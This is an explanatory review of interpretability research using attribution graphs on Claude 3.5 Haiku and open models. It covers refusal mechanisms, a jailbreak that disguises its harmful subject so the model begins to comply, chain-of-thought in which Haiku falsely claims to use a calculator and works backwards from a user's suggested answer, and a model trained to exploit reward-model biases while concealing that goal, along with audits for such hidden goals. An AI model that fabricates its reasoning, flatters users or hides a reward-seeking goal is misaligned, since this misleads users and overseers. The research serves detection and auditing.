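Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both. The prompt doesn't include the fact that the mixture is dangerous, so Haiku has to supply it. Its refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced that first token.

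In the graph, features for the words "bleach", "ammonia" and "cleaning" lead to features for the dangers of mixing these chemicals. The danger features, together with features for the chat format, activate "harmful request" features. These activate features for an assistant's refusal, which promote the word "I". The researchers say the boundaries between these last groups are fuzzy.

The graph also contains features for warning the user, but the assistant and refusal features suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues think finetuning may have trained Haiku so strongly to apologise and decline that it does so instead of giving a warning, which would also be appropriate here.

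They suppressed three groups of features in turn:

- Without the danger features, Haiku wrote the advertisement. It added a warning later, because the experiment left the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own response untouched.
- Without the "harmful request" features, Haiku wrote something closer to a public safety announcement. The information about the danger was still available, but it no longer led to a refusal.
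- Without the features for the chat format, Haiku began immediately with a warning not to mix the two. This fits the graph, in which those features help suppress the warning.

The random controls in Gemma showed that a model's usual answer is easy to disrupt. These results are more convincing because each intervention produced a different response, and the graph explains why. The graph predicts the switch to a warning particularly well.

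To find out how common the chain is, the researchers traced the global weights of a general "harmful request" feature. These weights are estimates of how features influence one another across prompts. Features for assassination, criminals and blackmail were among its inputs, and it led to refusal features deeper in the model. The correction to these weights (TWERA) favours features that are often active together, so the weights alone are weak evidence that a blackmail feature activates a "harmful request" feature.

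Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a dataset for testing refusals, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and they were strongly connected to one another in the global weights. This is one of the few Haiku results based on a large set of prompts.

The output directions of these features form several loose groups with different meanings, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no test for harm. The features still fall into two broad kinds. Some respond to a particular danger, such as a backdoor in software, mostly in ordinary text. These feed into others that respond to many kinds of harmful request, usually in a chat. The researchers suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining,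 and that finetuning then connects them to general "harmful request" features that trigger refusals.

### A jailbreak that hid its subject

In the jailbreak study, part of this chain is missing. The prompt asks for dangerous instructions but disguises the word that names their subject, so Haiku has to decode it before responding. Haiku decodes the word, begins to comply, and then refuses.

The graph for the decoded word resembles the one for the "DAG" acronym. Separate features promote separate letters, and their effects add up to the right output. But Haiku never combines the letters into an internal representation of the word's meaning. Features for "rabbit" were active long before Haiku wrote that word in the carrot poem, but here no features represent the dangerous subject until the word is in the text, so nothing activates the "harmful request" features before then.

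Haiku didn't refuse immediately after writing the word either. Features for the subject were active, but features for a request to make it were not. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of the activity they showed when the question was asked directly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that attention had failed to connect the subject with the request for instructions.

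Inserting a feature for the specific request right after the decoded word activated the "harmful request" features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Inserting features for the general subject never raised the probability of refusal above 6%. Refusal therefore seems to require a representation of what the user wants, not just of a dangerous topic. The request feature was inserted at 10 times its later activation, so the size of the effect is artificial.

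Once Haiku had restated the request in its own words, the features for the specific request rose to about 80% of their activity on the direct question. By then Haiku was in the middle of a sentence, which it tended to finish before refusing. The researchers say that refusing competes with continuing a grammatical sentence, and that Haiku can more easily refuse when a new sentence starts.

The graph captures this last step only partly. When the researchers switched off the features for the start of a sentence, the result depended on whether they let attention patterns change, so attention must account for much of the mechanism. The graphs also can't show why a feature stayed inactive, which is the central question about a late refusal. This account describes one prompt, and small changes to the prompt's wording could make Haiku refuse earlier.

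### Refusal directions in open models

Most research on refusal in open models starts from a direction in the model's activity rather than an attribution graph. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction can control a chat model's refusals, as Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) recount in *Feature Drift*. Arditi's team calculated this direction by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless instructions from its average activity on harmful ones. Removing the direction prevented refusals, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless prompts.

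*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how the finding of a single refusal direction could be compatible with the loose groups of features in Haiku. It found that different kinds of refusal and non-compliance have different directions, but that steering along any of them had much the same effect. As the steering strength increased, the model refused more prompts, including harmless ones. A model can therefore have several internal representations of reasons to refuse that all influence the same decision.

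Other studies trace what produces the direction. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* calculated how activity in early layers affects it and found interpretable features related to the content of the prompt. These are the closest match in open models to the specific-harm features in Haiku. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) ranked 260,956 connections between a model's components by their effect on the direction. When the researchers disabled the top 3,000, refusals of 64 harmful prompts fell from 93.8% to 20.3%. Disabling randomly chosen connections had little effect on the model's tendency to refuse. Most of the refusals therefore depend on a small share of the connections, but the ranking doesn't show which concepts pass along them.

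*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) used transcoders to follow refusal-related features in layers 18 to 24 of the chat version of Gemma 2. The features were barely active while the model continued a harmful text. When the researchers inserted the tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn, the features became strongly active and the model switched to refusing. Haiku's refusal also depends on features for the chat format. *CRaFT* (2026), by researchers outside Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs of refusal.

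*Risk and Refusal* (2026) shows how difficult this still is. It studies how models respond when users disclose suicidal thoughts, but the chat models in its main experiments lacked either open weights or compatible transcoders, so the researchers drew graphs for responses from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B instead. Qwen2.5 1.5B had no transcoders either, so they traced its responses through Qwen3 1.7B. Such a graph can show how Qwen3 processes the text, but not why Qwen2.5 wrote it. The paper presents all its graphs as descriptive and makes no causal claims from them.

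The August 2025 joint review of open-model work doesn't list a refusal or known-entity circuit among its examples. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that behaviours in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku.

### Do the dictionaries contain refusal features?

In the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues mention that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. This is a problem for the *Circuit-Tracer* package's demonstration on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, one of the most accessible open examples, because it uses transcoders trained on the base model. According to *CircuitSteer* (2026), base Gemma 2 2B doesn't reliably refuse, so its transcoders had few refusals to learn from.

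An experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat shows how much a sparse autoencoder's training text can matter. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the model, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of text. One was trained on the Pile, the collection of general text also used to train the Qwen3 4B transcoders, and the other on real conversations with chatbots. The paper then tested how well each could reconstruct the refusal direction.

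A single feature from the conversation-trained autoencoder did better than 32 features from the Pile-trained one. The conversation-trained feature is active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The most similar Pile feature is active on words about harmful subjects in general, such as "terrorists". This resembles the difference between the two kinds of feature in Haiku, and it suggests that a dictionary trained on general text could show the start of the refusal chain without its middle.

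The researchers also trained both kinds of autoencoder on the base version of Qwen. The one trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile, so the training text mattered more than the model version for finding refusal features.

This result weakens one argument for Anthropic's account of finetuning. The lack of refusal features in dictionaries trained on pretraining data could mean that finetuning creates those features, or that the data contained too few refusals for the dictionaries to represent features that already existed.

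Results for Gemma are more encouraging. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Yeo, Prakash and colleagues took autoencoders trained on base Gemma and trained them further on conversations. The original autoencoders reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86 (1 is a perfect match), and the extra training raised this to 0.98. An autoencoder trained on a base model can therefore preserve most of the direction, but may spread it over many features that are hard to label.

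Galichin and colleagues tested whether such features have any effect in Gemma 2 2B. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on the base model, then picked the 64 that most strongly distinguished harmful from harmless instructions in the chat model. A combination of these features matched the refusal direction only moderately (similarity 0.51), but removing the combination from the chat model's activity disabled refusals about as effectively as removing the full direction.

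Galichin and colleagues repeated the selection using activity from the base model. Only 5 of the 64 features were the same, and the resulting combination had much less effect on refusals. They conclude that finetuning changes when existing features become active, which they call feature drift. The result supports the idea that finetuning connects existing concepts to refusal, but it doesn't rule out new features. The crosscoder comparison of Gemma 2 found four refusal-related features specific to the chat model.

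Transcoders may miss more or less of the refusal mechanism than the sparse autoencoders used in all these tests. Now that Gemma 3 has chat transcoders, tracing the same refusal with base and chat transcoders would show how much the base ones leave out. Google DeepMind released its chat-model tools partly for studying refusals and jailbreaks, and its interpretability team has published a demonstration of safety-related features in the 27-billion-parameter chat model.

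Better training data may help less with invented answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied an autoencoder trained on a base model to the chat version and compared cases where the chat model declined to answer with cases where it answered wrongly. Several features distinguished the two, including ones for hedging, official language and apologies, but none marked an invented answer. The autoencoder may have missed such a feature because it was trained on the base model. But if the chat model works like Haiku, there may be no such feature, because Haiku's invented answers seem to occur when its default of declining to answer is suppressed, which doesn't require a separate signal.

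## Can the graphs show reasoning that the model does not state?

They can on a few prompts. Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku helped researchers distinguish written reasoning that matches the model's computation from reasoning it made up. Graphs of a specially trained variant of Claude show how a concealed goal affects its answers. In both studies, though, the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. Other groups have used graphs to look for unfaithful reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B, but nobody seems to have drawn them for an open model with a hidden goal.

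### Three pieces of written working

Models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Haiku's textbook account of adding 36 and 59 was unfaithful in this sense, but Haiku gave it after answering. Lindsey and colleagues also studied three cases in which Haiku wrote out its steps first.

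One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that Haiku computed the square root of 64 to find it, so the researchers count its written working as faithful.

Another problem required cos(23423), which Haiku can't calculate directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contains no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. But the graph is incomplete, and they acknowledge that Haiku may have done something that the graph doesn't show. For example, Haiku could have favoured certain digits because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1.

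In the last case, Haiku needed the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so a cosine of 0.8 would give 4. In the graph, features for "4" and "5" activate features for dividing 4 by 5, which promote the digit 8. Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer and presented the result as the cosine. The researchers call this motivated reasoning.

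A reader who checked only the number would probably not have noticed. The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the backwards path by suppressing each group of features in it, which weakened the groups further along. Suppressing the "say 8" features or those for dividing 4 by 5 made Haiku less likely to write an 8, and suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved its response away from 0.8.

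The researchers then varied the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku's working consistently ended at the suggested number. On the square-root problem, Haiku always calculated that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, sometimes after second-guessing itself.

This second test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the transcoder. But it doesn't require a graph either, and earlier studies had detected unfaithful reasoning with similar prompt changes. The graph adds information about how Haiku used the suggestion, which it divided by 5 to get the value it needed.

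Many studies call a chain of thought unfaithful if a hint affected the answer but the text doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such a text may only be incomplete, since a short explanation can't include everything that influenced a model. They tested Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on multi-step questions, and in some models, more than half of the chains flagged as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. The objection has less force against the Haiku example, because Haiku left out the hint and also presented a number as the value of a cosine when it had obtained that number by division.

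### Why did Haiku use the hint?

The graph doesn't explain why Haiku worked backwards. Attention heads carried information about the user's "4" to the place where Haiku wrote the cosine, but the method takes attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for using hints or for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were involved, but they couldn't check this with their graphs. This is a serious gap because anyone who wanted to train Haiku to stop doing this would need to know the cause.

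Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to explain attention patterns. A head's attention score (before the model converts it into a weight) depends on the vector $x_q$ at the position that receives information and the vector $x_k$ at the position that might supply it. Each vector is approximately a sum of feature directions $v$ multiplied by their activations, so the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

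$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j\right)$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ is part of the model's weights, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations at the two positions. A large term identifies a pair of features that made the head attend.

Kamath and colleagues applied this method to several Haiku prompts. The cosine problem wasn't among them, but one example also involves an answer that the user proposes. When a user asks whether 18+5=23, Haiku correctly answers "Yes", but the researchers found no clear evidence that it first calculates the sum. Instead, some attention heads respond when two parts of a statement fit together, and others respond when they don't. In this example, a feature for numbers 5 apart, active on "23", interacts with a feature active on the "5". The same heads help Haiku determine whether a banana is yellow.

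Haiku can therefore check a proposed answer without working out its own. It is unknown whether these heads matter when the problem is too hard for Haiku. Researchers outside Anthropic could look for the cause of motivated reasoning in Qwen3 1.7B, since Neuronpedia can include attention features in that model's graphs. They would first need to find out whether such a small model works backwards from hints.

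### Can a program detect unfaithful reasoning?

Lindsey and colleagues hoped that faithful and unfaithful reasoning might leave different patterns in the graphs, which a program could learn to recognise. Researchers have tried two versions of this idea on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether each step of Llama's working was correct. The classifier's inputs were statistics from the step's attribution graph, such as the number of active features and the density of their connections.

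On synthetic arithmetic problems, the classifier ranked a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative method. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. To catch 95% of the errors, the classifier also had to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in the word problems. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57% on the word problems, so the patterns didn't transfer well.

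In one case, the graph helped Zhao and colleagues correct an error by Llama. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama added 5 and 9 but then multiplied by 7 instead of adding 7. The researchers found an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer and set it to zero. Llama then added 7 before multiplying and reached the right answer, 147.

But an incorrect step can still be faithful. Llama may well have written down exactly the multiplication it performed, whereas Haiku's 0.8 was roughly right but didn't come from the calculation Haiku described.

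*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs, built with Zhao's transcoders, to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. The method traces only a few informative tokens in each sentence of the reasoning, because full graphs for a long text would take too much memory. A neural network compresses each sentence's graph into a vector. The method then compares the sequence of these vectors with a second sequence, based on the model's ordinary activity as it processes the sentences, and labels the reasoning unfaithful if the two differ enough.

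A method that uses compressed attribution graphs to detect unfaithful chains of thought from Llama was 69% to 78% accurate on four sets of questions about logic, facts, maths and biology. A language model that judged only the written text scored between 53% and 74%. The graphs therefore seem to add useful information, but the labels used to measure accuracy are imperfect. People decided which chains were unfaithful by looking for signs such as a justification added after the fact, and they couldn't see what Llama had computed. The compressed graphs can flag a suspicious text, but people can't read them, so a researcher would still need an ordinary attribution graph to discover that the model had computed something like "4 divided by 5".

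Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, avoided the need for human judgement by training a model to be unfaithful. They finetuned Gemma 3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model answered 98% of the questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and its written reasoning never mentioned a hint. They then applied Google DeepMind's cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which had learned their features from the original Gemma. Where the CLTs reconstructed the finetuned model's activity badly, finetuning had presumably added something.

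The changes were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. But the part specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change, and the transcoders couldn't distinguish the use of a hint from harmless changes in format. Singhal and Kumar used the transcoders to detect anomalies, which doesn't require attribution graphs.

*Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* used probes on Qwen2.5 7B and could consistently predict, from the model's activity at the end of its written reasoning, which option a hint had suggested. As in the planning studies, this shows that the information is present but not how the model uses it. None of these studies of open models traces a path as specific as the one in Haiku, from a user's suggestion to an invented intermediate step.

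### A model trained to please reward models

The other investigation concerns the Claude variant with a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues trained it to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it was doing so. The journalist Benj Edwards described it as a customised version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) summarises the several stages of training. Marks's team first trained the model on invented documents that describe 52 biases in reward models. For example, according to these documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish. The team then finetuned the model on responses that exploited the biases and used reinforcement learning to strengthen this behaviour and the concealment.

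The later stages of training left out a few biases as a test. The model began to exploit these too, although it had only read about them. Lindsey and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models, as well as any particular habits.

The graphs for this strategy use the variant's separate 10-million-feature CLT. Its training text included the invented documents but no conversations and no examples from the later stages. One of its features represents the reward-model biases. In text like the CLT's training data, this feature is active almost only at mentions of the biases or of the fictional Oxford study that supposedly discovered them.

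The feature is active in conversations regardless of the topic. When the researchers put 100 short questions and statements into the chat format, the feature was active on all of them. Without the format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which makes sense because one of the biases concerns poems. Five other features that seemed related to the biases were active on 19% to 100% of the formatted prompts and on at most 3% of the unformatted ones.

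The CLT was not trained on conversations, so the connection to the chat format probably comes from the model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that finetuning tied the idea of reward-model biases to the Assistant, the character that the model plays in a chat. The evidence supports only the claim that a representation of the biases is active throughout a chat and affects the response when the topic is relevant, which is more modest than their description of the model as "thinking" about the biases all the time.

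### Suppressing the hidden goal

The attribution graphs show that the bias features act together with features for the topic of the request. When a user asks for a one-line poem, the model writes the poem and then adds an unrequested verse about having written it. In the graph for the start of this verse, the bias features and features for poetry together activate features for adding something to a finished text. When a user asks about top law schools, the model lists five and then changes the subject, often advising the user to vote or to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime. Here the bias features act together with features for law.

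In each case, the researchers suppressed the bias features:

| Behaviour | Did training reward it? | Before | With bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse about the poem just written | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advice to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advice to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming chocolate as the best soup ingredient | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The percentages for 9-1-1 and voting come from 50 sampled responses, so 6% is three responses. The drops are large, and they affect behaviours that have little in common except the hidden goal. But the bias features are active in every chat, and suppressing any group of features like that could disrupt a response. The result would be more convincing with a comparison to other always-active features.

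In the chocolate graph, by contrast, the bias features promote "Chocolate" only weakly. Most of the support comes from features for ordinary cooking, including herbs, which promote the word directly rather than through the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had also given the model a "hardwired" habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the topic is food. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer, presumably because the remaining support for "Chocolate" was weaker than the support for another answer.

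The general goal therefore explains only part of the model's behaviour. If further training removed the goal, the model might still put chocolate in soup.

### Open versions of the hidden-goal model

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released a similar model based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, together with its training data. They used the same invented documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The Llama version also exploits biases it encountered only in the documents. After further training to conceal its goal, it almost never revealed the goal, even when the automated questioner had been told what it was.

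They examined it with a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's responses, one was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it recommended a film or wrote a number with needless decimal places. The same feature was active on the invented documents. Llama therefore also seems to have linked the separate habits to what it had learned about reward models.

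This result is encouraging because the autoencoder had never processed the invented documents, whereas the CLT for the Claude variant had. But in the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who didn't already know about the biases could easily have dismissed it. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

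Other researchers have tested different tools on the Llama version. *Introspection Adapters (2026)* trained an add-on that makes models describe behaviours they have learned. Across 100 general questions, the model with this add-on admitted to 16 of the 52 behaviours, but never to the goal of maximising reward-model scores. *Diff Mining (2026)* looked for tokens whose scores finetuning had changed. It found "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in one of the biases) and "AI", which hints at the common theme.

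None of these three studies used attribution graphs, probably because none of the open transcoders described earlier covers a model this large. Researchers could use the public training data to give the same goal to Gemma 3 27B, which already has transcoders. They would then have to test whether transcoders trained on the original Gemma can represent the new goal. The Llama autoencoder suggests they might, but Singhal and Kumar's experience with hints suggests the relevant signal could be hard to isolate.

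### What can a safety audit conclude?

Lindsey and colleagues see their results as a step towards audits that could find deception or covert goals in a model's internal activity, but they warn against relying on the method for this yet. They started the chain-of-thought study with a clear guess about the result. For the hidden-goal study, they knew which biases Marks's team had trained into the model, and their CLT's training data included documents that described those biases. A real auditor may have no such documents and no idea which of millions of features to examine.

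The researchers' knowledge doesn't invalidate the positive findings. If suppressing a feature stops a model from exploiting reward-model biases, that result is evidence about the model, regardless of how they found the feature. But their knowledge makes the studies a poor guide to how often an audit would succeed.

A failure to find anything is much harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters, so a clean result should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. Suppose, for example, that 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden goal, and an audit detects a quarter of them with no false alarms. It catches 25 models and passes the other 975, of which 75 have the goal. Passing the audit therefore lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 7.7%.

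Estimating a real detection rate requires many models whose hidden behaviours are known to the scorers but not to the auditor. Anthropic's *AuditBench* provides 56 such models based on Llama 3.3 70B, and a second set based on Qwen3 32B. The 56 models cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and were trained not to admit to them. The first *AuditBench* results show that even a useful tool may not lead to a correct diagnosis. The AI agents running the audits sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate its signal from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence.

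Attribution graphs could run into the same problems because they are large, even after pruning. For now, they seem better suited to following up a suspicion than to searching for faults in a model. For example, an auditor who notices that a model keeps recommending chocolate could use a graph to investigate whether the cause is a narrow habit, a broader goal or both.

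## How far can the graphs be trusted?

Attribution graphs are a good source of hypotheses about a model, but they are incomplete and sometimes misleading as descriptions of it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When a graph is readable, its main predictions usually hold in the original model, but its finer predictions become unreliable after a few layers. Evidence from 2026 also suggests that training rewards cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the type of transcoder Anthropic used for Haiku, for leaving out intermediate steps.

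The figure of a quarter is an impression, and Lindsey and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify. It also depends on the prompts they chose, so a random sample of ordinary conversations could give a very different figure.

### How much do the features capture?

Ameisen and colleagues measured how accurately their largest dictionaries reproduce the outputs of the models' MLP layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the same for a CLT they trained at ByteDance on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base.

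| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million | 1.2 million |
| Text used to train it | about 3 billion tokens | about 16 billion tokens | 3.2 billion tokens |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% | 27.1% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 | 360 |

Haiku's features miss about a fifth of what its MLP layers do, nearly twice the share that 18L's features miss, even though Haiku's dictionary is larger and more of its features are active. The Haiku findings therefore rest on a rougher approximation than the one Ameisen and colleagues used to develop the method. The gap between Haiku and Qwen3 is less informative, because the groups that studied them may have normalised their errors differently.

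The error also varies by layer. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed every layer of Qwen3 the same number of active features, the error was 5% to 12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Middle layers tend to contain more abstract features, so the approximation may be worst where a graph would be most interesting.

The replacement model for 18L, which runs on these features without corrections, predicts the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made this test deliberately hard by using only prompts that 18L completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the many tokens that are easy to guess. The 50% doesn't mean that half of the graphs are wrong, because attribution graphs come from the local replacement model, which adds the errors back in.

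### How much of a graph is unexplained?

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and prompt tokens, and how much from error nodes. The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs. If $e_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from error nodes, and $I_v$ is the node's influence on the output, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v I_v\,(1 - e_v)}{\sum_v I_v}$$

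The replacement score, which researchers also used to compare dictionaries for GPT-2, measures whole paths back to the prompt's tokens. A high replacement score is harder to achieve than high completeness because part of the input can be unexplained at every step of a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, completeness is 0.80 regardless of path length, but the replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 for two-step paths and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 for four-step paths.

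Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a pair of graphs in which 18L completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The CLT graph has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders (PLTs) has nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. The path lengths for the Copenhagen prompt, 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, suggest why the replacement scores differ so much, since a shorter path has fewer steps at which influence can be lost. Each of these comparisons uses one pair of graphs for one prompt. If a CLT shortens a path by omitting a step that the model really performs, its replacement score improves even though the graph explains the model less accurately.

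The Qwen3 study is a more useful source of averages. The best of its four CLT designs had an average completeness of 0.902 and an average replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts, so almost 40% of the influence on the output started from error nodes. The other three designs had replacement scores between 0.577 and 0.589. Zhuo and colleagues left out prompts whose answer had already appeared in the text. This excludes simple copying, which the graphs explain particularly badly.

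Scores from different sets of prompts are hard to compare. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which builds graphs from a different kind of feature, found that both scores rose as conversations got longer but could not explain why.

A reader usually sees only a pruned graph, which explains less than the full graph. On the prompt about the International Advanced Security Group, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27. The simplified diagrams in the two Anthropic papers explain even less, but nobody knows how much less. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because they leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features indicating that a prompt is about maths. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out a similar gap in earlier work by Marks and colleagues on circuits of autoencoder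 features, where the circuits they actually interpreted scored only 0.21 for faithfulness, a measure of how much of the model's performance a circuit preserves.

### Does the original model respond as the graph predicts?

A graph could have perfect scores and still describe the wrong mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs is only a behavioural test, because two mechanisms that always give the same output would both pass it. Interventions provide more independent evidence. When researchers swapped California features into the Dallas prompt, Haiku itself answered "Sacramento", as predicted. The prediction would probably have failed if the transcoder had misrepresented Haiku's computation.

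Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' predictions more systematically, on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. This supports using total influence to prune the graphs.

The researchers then compared the graph's predicted influence of one feature on another with the actual effect of removing the earlier feature. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no effect, or the reverse.

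This correlation somewhat overstates the agreement. Each intervention covered the feature's own layer and the next two, and within that range the method almost guarantees the direct effects. The comparison also ignored signs, so it didn't test whether the graph correctly predicts if one feature will strengthen or weaken another.

Their broadest test covered the whole local replacement model. They made the same change to the activity at one token position in both 18L and its local replacement, kept the attention patterns fixed, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, which is consistent with that similarity because a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

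The cosine one layer later was between about 0.6 and 0.8, depending on where and how the researchers made the change. Over more layers, the directions gradually diverged and the sizes became very different. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization caused the size differences. The original model rescales its vectors after a change, but the local replacement keeps the old denominators.

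Larger dictionaries reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately, but their responses to a change were slightly less faithful in direction and much less faithful in magnitude. So the size of Haiku's dictionary is no reason to assume that its graphs are more faithful than 18L's.

The many successful interventions on Haiku are compatible with these results because they test much coarser predictions. Researchers usually change a whole group of features, choose the range of layers with the largest effect, and check whether other groups and the answer move in the expected direction. A graph also implies how much any single feature at any layer will affect any other. So it is reasonable to believe that Texas features help Haiku reach "Austin", but not to rely on the exact strengths along a path of several steps.

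### What do the graphs miss?

Many failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from features on the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer. These edges correctly show that Haiku copied the name, but not why it attended to that word.

Researchers had already explained this behaviour in very small models with only attention layers. In those models, attention heads called induction heads find where the current word appeared earlier and look at the word that followed it. "Sally" followed "Aunt" before, so the model predicts it again. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backwards here.

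Multiple-choice questions are a more serious example because the missing part is hard to guess. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph shows features on the letter B leading to the answer "B", but not the computation that identified 1945 as correct. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three "correct answer" features, and interventions showed that these were crucial.

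Error nodes can also block an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a prompt that used scrambled spelling to ask for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see features for refusal at the end of the prompt but not what had caused them. The CLT would have been trained on few texts like this, so it reconstructed the model's activity badly. This is a significant weakness for safety work, because attackers often use unusual text to get around a model's safeguards. The problem also occurs on open models. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

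A graph normally shows only active features, but a feature can matter because something has kept it inactive. For example, the researchers knew to look for suppressed "can't answer" features on the Michael Jordan prompt because they had compared it with the Michael Batkin prompt. Without such a comparison, they would have to search tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest testing which features would become active if one other feature were removed.

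Finally, features are often more specific than the labels people give them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say during" feature, but no feature was active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew, although larger dictionaries capture more of the model's activity. Researchers can group some related features into supernodes, but only by hand and for one prompt at a time. This makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism is common, because the graphs for two prompts could show different features even if Haiku uses the same mechanism on both.

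### Does training reward cross-layer transcoders for skipping steps?

The failures above mostly leave visible gaps, but a CLT could also produce a graph that looks complete and has too few steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) argues that training encourages this.

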